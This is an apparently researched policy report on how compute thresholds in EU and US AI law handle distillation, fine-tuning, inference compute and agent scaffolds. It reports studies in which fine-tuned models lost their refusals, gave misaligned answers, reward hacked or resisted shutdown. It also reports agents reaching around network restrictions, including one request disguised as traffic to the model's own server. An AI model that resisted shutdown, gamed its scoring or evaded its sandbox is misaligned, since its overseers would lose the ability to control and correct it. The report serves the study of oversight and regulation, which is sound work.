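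Whether the threshold should be raised or lowered depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that frontier has moved up, which is a reason to raise the threshold. If the aim is to catch every model that could do serious damage, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler recognise both reasons and add that cheaper computing brings more and smaller companies over any fixed threshold, which makes the duties more burdensome and supervision more expensive. Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would exempt Llama 3.1 405B and the example company's first model from the presumption.

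### Distillation

A teacher model's answers are more informative than ordinary text, so a model distilled from them needs less training to reach a given level of capability. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and related techniques reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten.

The estimate is probably too high as a general rule. It draws on examples such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers trained on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4 with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Orca did not match its teachers in every respect, so the ratio partly reflects a weaker model. A better comparison is between a distilled model and one that performs equally well but was trained without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the distilled model then needs 60% less compute, a reduction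 by a factor of 2.5. They also cite roughly tenfold reductions when a new model learns from an earlier one, but those experiments involved reinforcement learning agents, so they are weaker evidence about language models.

A 2.5-fold reduction is still enough to take a model from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to 8 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Whether the reduction counts legally depends on the rules in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers must include all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The guidelines expressly exclude the compute that trained a teacher model, but include the compute that generated synthetic data (training data produced by a model) if the data are not public. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the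 compute for all 100. Providers can leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to distinguish the data from other public text.

Suppose a developer distils the larger model from the earlier example, which has 500 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The student has 50 billion active parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated for this purpose.

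- Training the student takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing the teacher's tokens takes about 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP, since generating text requires only the forward calculation.
- The total is 4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and none of the teacher's 3 × 10^26 counts.

If the developer had asked the teacher for ten answers to each question and kept one, generating the answers would have taken 10^25 FLOP by itself, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 would have put the student over the EU threshold. The EU rule therefore catches some distillation, but whether it does depends on how wastefully the developer produced the data, which is only loosely related to how capable the student is. A developer that bought the answers from a closed model would also struggle to estimate the compute used to generate them. The European Commission asks for estimates within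 30%, and a customer rarely knows how many active parameters the seller's model has.

According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, a distilled version of a general-purpose model is still a general-purpose model because the original's compute counts. The same would apply to a quantised version, which stores the original's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. This is hard to reconcile with the annex's treatment of teacher models, although the annex deals mainly with the 10^25 test and the commentary with the lower threshold for being a general-purpose model. Even if the firm is right, providers of these versions would have documentation and copyright duties but would not have to carry out the systemic-risk assessment that would address loss of control.

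The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause.

The deletion made little difference to small operators. The original Act put its duties on large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have made a frontier model but would not have been a large developer. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller, cheaper models that the largest laboratories make from their own larger ones. Those models still matter because a laboratory can release one while keeping the larger model private. Pistillo and Villalobos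 describe this arrangement and recommend covering every model distilled from one that crossed the threshold.

They also propose a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. At the end of 2024 they counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above that level, few enough for regulators to supervise. The number has surely grown, and many developers now train partly on text that other models wrote. If any training on such text counted as distillation, the lower threshold would in practice become the usual one.

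### Building on existing weights

A developer can also add new parameters to a smaller trained model and then train the enlarged model, which is called model expansion. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. Most of the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, so the savings could be quite different for frontier models.

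The EU's rules cover part of this route. A provider that merges several models, or starts from an existing one, must count the compute used to train the original weights. Two training runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same model therefore total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. California's total also includes the compute used for later modifications.

Counting the compute from every stage of training doesn't correct for the compute that expansion saves. Suppose a capability would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch and expansion cuts that by 76%. The whole process then takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. In one of the comparisons, training the small starting model took only 1% of the total compute, so including it made almost no difference. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lower thresholds for expanded models, at 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU.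 A regulator could check a developer's training records for expansion, but how far to lower the threshold would depend on the method and change as methods improved.

### More computing at the time of use

Every route so far reduces training compute. An operator can also improve a finished model's performance by using more compute each time it runs (inference compute). The operator can have the model reason at length before answering, or write many answers and select the best. In one coding experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, generating ten times as many answers improved the results as much as using five times the training compute.

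One general estimate is that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute substitutes for roughly 100 times more training compute. Beyond that, gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. By this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if its user raised the compute for each request from about 10^11 FLOP to 10^14. Both legal thresholds are based on training compute, so neither would count the added inference compute.

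Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would use this method to avoid regulation, because it makes every request more expensive and the product hard to sell widely. That reasoning applies much less well to a small operator with one agent than to a company with millions of customers. A million requests at 10^14 FLOP each use 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the compute needed to train a 10^26 FLOP model.

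Selecting the best of many answers works when something can check them, as a test suite does for code, but the real-world actions involved in loss of control are harder to check and repeat. An agent that had to try a hundred ways of registering for a server would leave a hundred records. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues observe that with earlier, weaker models, developers gained more by improving the model than by generating more of its poor answers. Extra computing helps good models far more than bad ones, so the gap is widest for models just below a threshold.

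The EU's training compute total covers activities that enhance a model before deployment, so it excludes computing that customers do afterwards. It includes some of the training behind reasoning models, because developers must count the compute the model uses to generate private data for its own training, as well as the compute used to update its weights. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that a cutoff based on training may miss the real source of capability as developers turn to reasoning, unless regulators interpret the words "used for its training" quite broadly. He expects many more companies to produce frontier models if scale stops being the main route to progress. He wrote in early 2025, when reports that pre-training was reaching its limits were new, and he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about them.

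Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the training total. A company that both trains and runs its model could do this, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because it doesn't know how much compute its users will use. Hundreds of models would also come close enough to the threshold to need monitoring. A count like this only works if it applies to whoever runs the model.

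### Other triggers

Legislators could instead test what models can do, look at how much developers spend, or let a regulator choose which models to cover.

#### Capability tests

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. Heim and Koessler agree that they are a better proxy for risk than training compute, but object that nobody can test a model before it exists and that a proper evaluation takes far more work than adding up operations. Someone must also decide which models to test. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than a million models on Hugging Face, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Llama. A model's test results can also change once someone connects it to better software.

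A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, combined a compute threshold with a capability test. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft would have covered any model trained with enough compute that a person could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The test would have kept pace with better algorithms without a new vote. Legislators removed it from the final version, perhaps because a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model qualified.

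#### Developer spending

A spending test is as easy to apply as a compute threshold, and SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used both. The objection is that cost is an even poorer guide to danger than compute. The same training run costs less as chips get cheaper, and distillation is designed to produce capable models cheaply. A spending test works well for limiting duties to companies that can afford them, but it cannot catch a dangerous model from a small developer because it is meant to exempt small developers.

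#### Designation by a regulator

The European Commission has been able to designate individual models below its threshold since 2 August 2025. Critics usually complain that a developer below the threshold can't know whether the Commission will later designate its model. Caputo raises the more practical problem that the Commission has limited staff and in effect relies on a small group of leading companies it already knows about. He expects the 10^25 figure to decide more cases than the word "presumed" suggests, because it gives officials a definite cutoff. The internal note that LexisNexis reported also suggests this, since it gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

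The legal standard is a further obstacle, because the Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small developer's model might match the best models of two years earlier and be able to copy itself between servers, yet not meet that standard. The Commission could argue that wide use gave it an equivalent impact, but that argument would fail if few people had downloaded the model.

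Of these triggers, only designation backed by capability testing could cover a dangerous model from a small developer, and none of the American laws provides for it. The EU could make it more practical by testing the most downloaded open-weight models below 10^25 FLOP, which are few enough for a modest team to handle. This would resemble Heim and Koessler's suggestion of combining compute with tests or with the number of users. This testing would miss obscure models and would usually happen after publication, when other people already had copies.

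## Modified copies of open-weight models

Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can modify it. The modified copy may behave differently from the version its developer tested, and the person who modified it may not have tested it at all. European and Californian rules both use compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, but a modification that uses very little compute can still change how the model behaves.

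### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to respond as its new training examples do. Pre-training alone produces a model that will continue almost any text, so developers fine-tune it for safety, training it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The refusals are in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar or chemistry, so further training can weaken them, even if no one intends it to.

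Protections that run on a developer's servers, such as filters on requests, do not come with downloaded weights. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy therefore starts with fewer safeguards than a customer of a closed model and may weaken the ones that remain.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a modifier as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

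The example company's first model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the line is 10^25. The company's fine-tuning took 3.6 × 10^19, about 280,000 times less. The gap is easier to picture in terms of data. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so they cancel out of the formula for training compute:

modification compute / original compute = new tokens / original tokens

The original developer trained the model on 25 trillion tokens. The company would become a provider only if it fine-tuned on more than a third of that amount, about 8.3 trillion tokens, and it used 30 million. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a given amount of new data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and it wanted to treat people who modify either kind equally.

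If a modifier can't know or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows the compute | Line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
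|---|---|---|---|
| Example company's first model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Example company's larger model | 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback is stricter in every row, by a factor of about 30 in the last two. A modifier can therefore face a lower threshold because the original developer was secretive, though this would rarely matter to a small operator. Even under the fallback, the example company's work on its first model used only about 1/93,000 of the threshold. Applying the same 30 million tokens to DeepSeek-V3 would take about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of the strictest threshold in the table.

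#### The Commission's reasons

The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough to concern regulators and companies that build on it. The modification would probably also involve a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright rules. For models with systemic risk, the Commission says the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification would change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

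This reasoning implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own risk assessment. That is true of some modifications. Any developer that publishes weights should expect somebody to remove the model's refusals, and it can test a copy without them before release. Side effects that surprise even the person doing the fine-tuning are much harder to foresee.

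In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. They suggest measuring the change directly, by comparing the original and modified models' scores on a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions. The amounts of compute and data used could serve as proxies that are easier to measure, once experiments have shown how well they predict changes in behaviour. The study leaves it to policymakers to decide how much change should make a model count as new.

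Behavioural tests would catch small modifications with large effects, which the one-third rule misses. But each copy would need its own tests, and there are far too many copies for a regulator to test.

An earlier draft would have covered slightly more modifications. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in April 2025 for modifying a model with systemic risk. It also proposed covering anyone whose modification took a smaller model's total above 10^25. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and someone else added 1.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 would have made the modifier a provider under the draft. Under the final guidelines the modifier normally isn't a provider, because the modification used only a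 sixth of the original compute. The AI Office assumed in April 2025 that no existing modification significantly changed systemic risk, so it did not expect either version to have much immediate effect.

#### Who answers for smaller modifications

A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the systemic-risk duties in Articles 52 and 55. These duties may still apply if the company uses the model only internally, because the Commission counts a model as on the market if it runs internal processes essential to a service for other people. An agent that manages a supplier's orders might well meet this test.

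*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the EU AI Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modified model complies when the modification falls below the threshold for treating the modifier as a provider. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. The modifier has no duty to tell the original provider what it changed.

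Orrick recommends that providers deal with modifications by contract. A provider could require customers to report modifications, allow audits and pay any fines that their changes cause. This might work for a company licensing a model to a few large customers, but it would do little about a stranger who downloads the weights and never contacts the developer.

Such terms can also disqualify a developer from the Act's open-source exemptions, which require that people be free to use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions but, Orrick notes, has not defined them. This matters less for the most capable models, because models with systemic risk do not get the exemptions anyway.

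The European Commission could still argue that a small modification made someone a provider, because compute is only an indicator of a significant change. A copy fine-tuned specifically to evade monitoring would be a good test case. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and ties these to the one-third figure. It also notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

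According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It expects these to intensify after August 2026 and plans to use its formal powers when they fail. Enforcement is therefore likely to concentrate on known companies, since officials can't hold discussions with a modifier they don't know exists.

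### California's unresolved wording

SB 53's compute total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This clearly stops a company from staying under 10^26 operations by dividing its own training into stages, but it is less clear how the rule applies when the preceding model belongs to someone else.

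According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the statute seems to require a fine-tuner to count the compute used to train the base model. If so, the example company would become a frontier developer by fine-tuning its larger model, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The company itself would use 9 × 10^19 FLOP, about what a machine sustaining 10^15 operations a second performs in a day.

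Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill became law, argues instead that the bill applies only to those who have personally used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute. On this reading, the bill puts no duties on people who fine-tune another company's model. A reader replied by quoting the sentence about preceding models and asking why the original training run wouldn't count.

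These arguments partly concern different definitions. The sentence about preceding models helps determine whether a model is a frontier model, but the definition of a frontier developer has a separate requirement about the compute a person has used. Together, they suggest that a modified copy can be a frontier model even if the person who modified it is not a frontier developer. This is the more natural reading, and under it the example company has no duties. But "used" is vague, so a prosecutor could argue that someone who builds on a trained model has used the compute behind it.

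The broader reading would affect large companies most. Curl's example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If Airbnb fine-tuned an above-threshold Qwen model for customer service, its revenue of more than $500 million could make it a large frontier developer. Out of Control cites a 2024 estimate that about 9,100 US companies have sales above that level, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Under the narrower reading, Curl says, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build products close to the frontier on open-weight models without coming under the law.

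A small company would have few duties even under the broader reading, because most of SB 53's requirements also depend on revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The example company would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to report an agent that copied itself to another server without harming anyone.

Curl proposes counting all the compute behind a model but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb and include a specialist software company, but it would also exclude the ten-person company. He assumes that California's Department of Technology could make the change itself, but it can only recommend one to the legislature (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

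A fine-tuner may also have no way of knowing whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Alibaba had not disclosed the compute used to train Qwen when Curl wrote, and he doubts that regulators could work it out either. In the EU, a modifier can at least use the fallback values. Curl adds that New York's attorney general will face similar questions because the RAISE Act also defines frontier models by compute. Whether a model exceeds the threshold will matter more as developers release larger open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B is below the American threshold, so nobody would become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it lightly.

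SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and Out of Control also raises the concern that the original developer might have to publish one because a stranger modified its weights. The concern is probably exaggerated, since the duty arises when a developer releases a version, and the stranger's version isn't the developer's release. But if the stranger has no duty to report either, nobody has to report on the modified copy. The legislature seems to have expected gaps of this kind. Out of Control quotes its finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

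### SB 1047's separate line

The vetoed SB 1047 explicitly addressed modified copies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the version it considered in June 2024 would have covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would also have become a developer, with the same duties as the original one.

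"Covered model derivatives" included copies that someone had fine-tuned with less compute, connected to tools or stripped of safeguards, and the original developer kept some responsibility for them. Before release, the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of a derivative causing such harm.

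| Rule | When the modifier takes on a developer's duties | Who answers for a smaller modification |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The modification uses more than a third of the original compute | Probably the original provider |
| SB 53, narrower reading | The modifier has itself used more than 10^26 operations | Nobody, apart from the original developer's duties for its own releases |
| SB 53, broader reading | The model's total, including the original training, is above 10^26 | The modifier |
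| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Fine-tuning a covered model takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The original developer |

SB 1047's compute threshold would have been about 330,000 times what the example company used for its larger model. The original developer would therefore have had to consider what companies like this one might do with the model. This approach makes clear who is responsible and puts the duty on the party best able to run expensive tests before release. But the developer must account for the actions of people it will never meet, which could discourage it from publishing weights at all.

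SB 1047 would not have required the original developer to control copies of a model after release. Its shutdown requirement covered only derivatives the developer controlled, and the committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. A developer would also have had to report when a covered model acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. With an open-weight model, the developer would usually have had to rely on the user to tell it about such behavior.

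### What small modifications do to safeguards

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals. That year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, including the 70-billion-parameter version, for less than $200 per model. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general abilities.

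Accidental damage to safeguards is more relevant to the example company. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened safeguards, though to a lesser extent. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own correspondence could therefore make it less safe without knowing. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and developers have since worked on training methods meant to make safeguards survive modification.

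Removing refusals makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests but doesn't necessarily give it new abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. This result is reassuring about gpt-oss-120b, but it came from the model's own developer and may not hold for later models.

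All three studies mainly concern misuse, because they measured whether a model would help a person do harm. A model that no longer refuses to write malicious software may still stop when its operator tells it to. Losing refusals could contribute to a loss of control if an agent came across a harmful shortcut that the original model would have declined to take, but these experiments did not test that.

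### Broader misalignment and stop instructions

Other experiments bear more directly on a model's tendency to undermine control. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without disclosing them. None of the examples mentioned AI or human control. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the modified model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The broader misalignment did not appear when the training requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from its flaws.

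These modifications use very little training compute by legal standards. If each of the 6,000 examples contained 500 tokens, the dataset would have 3 million tokens, a tenth as many as the example company used. Training the company's first model on them would take about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The EU's threshold is nearly three million times higher.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in open-weight models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in several model families, including in a model with only half a billion parameters. Some of their modified models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent, so fine-tuning had not simply broken them.

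Two further studies found that models resisted shutdown after narrow fine-tuning. Chua, Betley, Taylor and Evans (2025), in *Thought Crime*, fine-tuned reasoning models on narrow kinds of harmful behaviour and found that they gave deceptive answers and resisted being shut down. Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of a model exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. The tasks were minor, such as writing poems and simple functions, but GPT-4.1's later responses included attempts to avoid shutdown. A company could create similar data by accident if it trained an agent on records of successful work without checking how the agent had succeeded.

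The researchers generally chose training data that contained bad behaviour, so their results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect. The example company's correspondence would probably contain little deliberate deception. The models were also inconsistent, and the modified GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions. The damage may be fairly easy to repair, too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. But a company has to test its modified model to learn that it needs repairing, and neither the EU's rules for model providers nor SB 53, on its narrower reading, would require the example company to run such tests.

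None of these experiments showed a modified copy escaping its operator or measured whether modification made escape more likely. They mostly recorded what models wrote in response to questions and test scenarios. Resisting shutdown in a written scenario is evidence of a propensity, but a model that writes that it would copy itself may not try when given a real server and password. It would also need the skill to succeed, which fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code does not obviously provide.

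A more direct test would give the original and modified versions of an open-weight model the same tools and tasks in a sealed environment, tell each to stop partway through, and count how often each kept going. It would need to include copies fine-tuned for ordinary business purposes, since most small operators run those. If the modified copies stopped as reliably as the originals, the case for regulating people who make small modifications would rest mainly on the risk of misuse.

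## Agent scaffolds built around existing models

An operator can also change what a model can do by changing the software around it, without altering its weights. This software is called a scaffold, or a harness by many researchers. It can be very small. One open-source scaffold for programming tasks is mini-swe-agent, which its developers describe as a 100-line agent. A scaffold largely determines what an agent can access and how its operator can stop it, yet writing one uses no training compute.

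### The parts of a scaffold

A scaffold is software that calls a model in a loop. It assembles a prompt from the task, the operator's instructions and the record so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. As *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out, every step is a design choice, including when to retry and when to stop.

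The loop lets a model see its mistakes and try again, so it can finish tasks that it could not complete in one reply. The loop is also the easiest place to stop an agent, because a model does nothing between calls. But ending the program works only if nothing restarts it, and operators often run important software under a second program that restarts it after a crash. A loop also needs a firm limit, because an agent can keep going when it is failing. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one.

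Tools let the model act on the world. A tool that runs code is especially powerful because the model can use it to make more tools. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets reasoning tests for AI, gave OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, a sandbox for running code while it played puzzle games that come without instructions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). Astra wrote search programs and planners for each game, and small software libraries for the more involved ones. The researchers saw no sign that it tried to break out of the sandbox.

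The effects of an agent's actions can remain after its program ends. Ending the program doesn't recall an email or close a rented server, and an agent with a command line can start a second program that keeps running. Network restrictions prevent some of this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that when the network was left open, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the repository it was working on in 25 of them. A stricter set-up blocked these connections, along with a request that Google's Gemini had disguised as traffic to the model's own server. The agents were probably looking for shortcuts to an answer, not trying to escape anyone's control, but this shows that agents can look for ways around restrictions.

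A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to store the rest and select what the model sees again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measured the effect of these choices on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

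Memory also lets a task continue after the program running it stops. Anyone who restarts the scaffold with the saved files resumes the task, along with any malicious instructions an attacker added to them. A poor summary of those files could also omit an important instruction, such as an order to stop on Friday.

Credentials are the passwords, access keys and payment details that the scaffold holds. They determine which accounts and machines the model can reach, but don't make it more capable. They also give the operator a second way to intervene, since a bank can cancel a card even when nobody can find the agent's program. This fails if the agent has already used one credential to obtain others. The example company could cancel its payment card in minutes, but a server the agent had paid for in advance would keep running.

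A scaffold can call one model many times in parallel, or call several different models, and compare the results. This makes it more likely that at least one attempt succeeds, but it also gives the operator more copies to stop. If every copy depends on one company's hosted model, cancelling a single account key stops them all. The operator has to find and stop each copy individually when they run from downloaded weights on separate machines.

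### Same model, different software

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 games with two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between calls and to condense long conversations. The table gives the scores for each amount of reasoning the researchers allowed, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

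| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

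Astra scored higher using the adapter with no reasoning effort than using the Standard harness with maximum effort, and at a lower cost. The adapter gives the operator less visibility, because ARC Prize could read the notes in the Standard harness but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as the model's own score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised press coverage, including its own, for comparing that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, the new model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, about 55 points, and changing the scaffold added another 37.

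An outsider with no access to any developer's weights can also produce a big gain. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that he built as an independent researcher, with AI tools helping to write the code. ARC-AGI-2 is an older ARC Prize test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. Land's scaffold works in three steps:

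1. It asks models for up to 29 separate answers to a puzzle. Some attempts treat the puzzle as text, some as an image, and some write a program to solve it.
2. Three judges, which are also model calls, each read all the attempts with their reasoning and choose the best two.
3. The scaffold adds up the judges' choices and submits the two leading answers, since the test allows two guesses.

ARC Prize verified a score of 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, against 54.2% for the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more than a majority vote would have, because they sometimes recognised a correct answer that most attempts had missed. But they can't select an answer that no attempt contains, as in Land's example of a puzzle on which all 29 attempts failed.

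Programming scaffolds make much less difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds each, including the minimal mini-swe-agent. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 points, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the amount of text an agent processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality in investment banking tasks and a substantial effect on running time.

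These gaps are small partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left a better scaffold little room to help. The studies also compared competent scaffolds with each other rather than with no scaffold, and a model without one could not have edited a file.

Other results show wider gaps between scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports programming scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. That suggests stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. On a harder benchmark, however, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. *Mingbird* (2026), which presents a scaffold for small open models on a user's own computer, cites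 an experiment in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points.

No single correction would turn a model's test score into its score in a better scaffold. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, the same scaffold helped some models and hurt others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a test of reproducing published research.

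### What these gains say about autonomy

ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A player can usually lose a level without much harm and learn from the loss, and nobody in the game tries to cheat the player or asks for identification. An agent trying to rent a server without its operator's knowledge would have to deal with scams and identity checks. Land's approach also depends on making many attempts in private and submitting only the best, which an agent can't do with a bank transfer.

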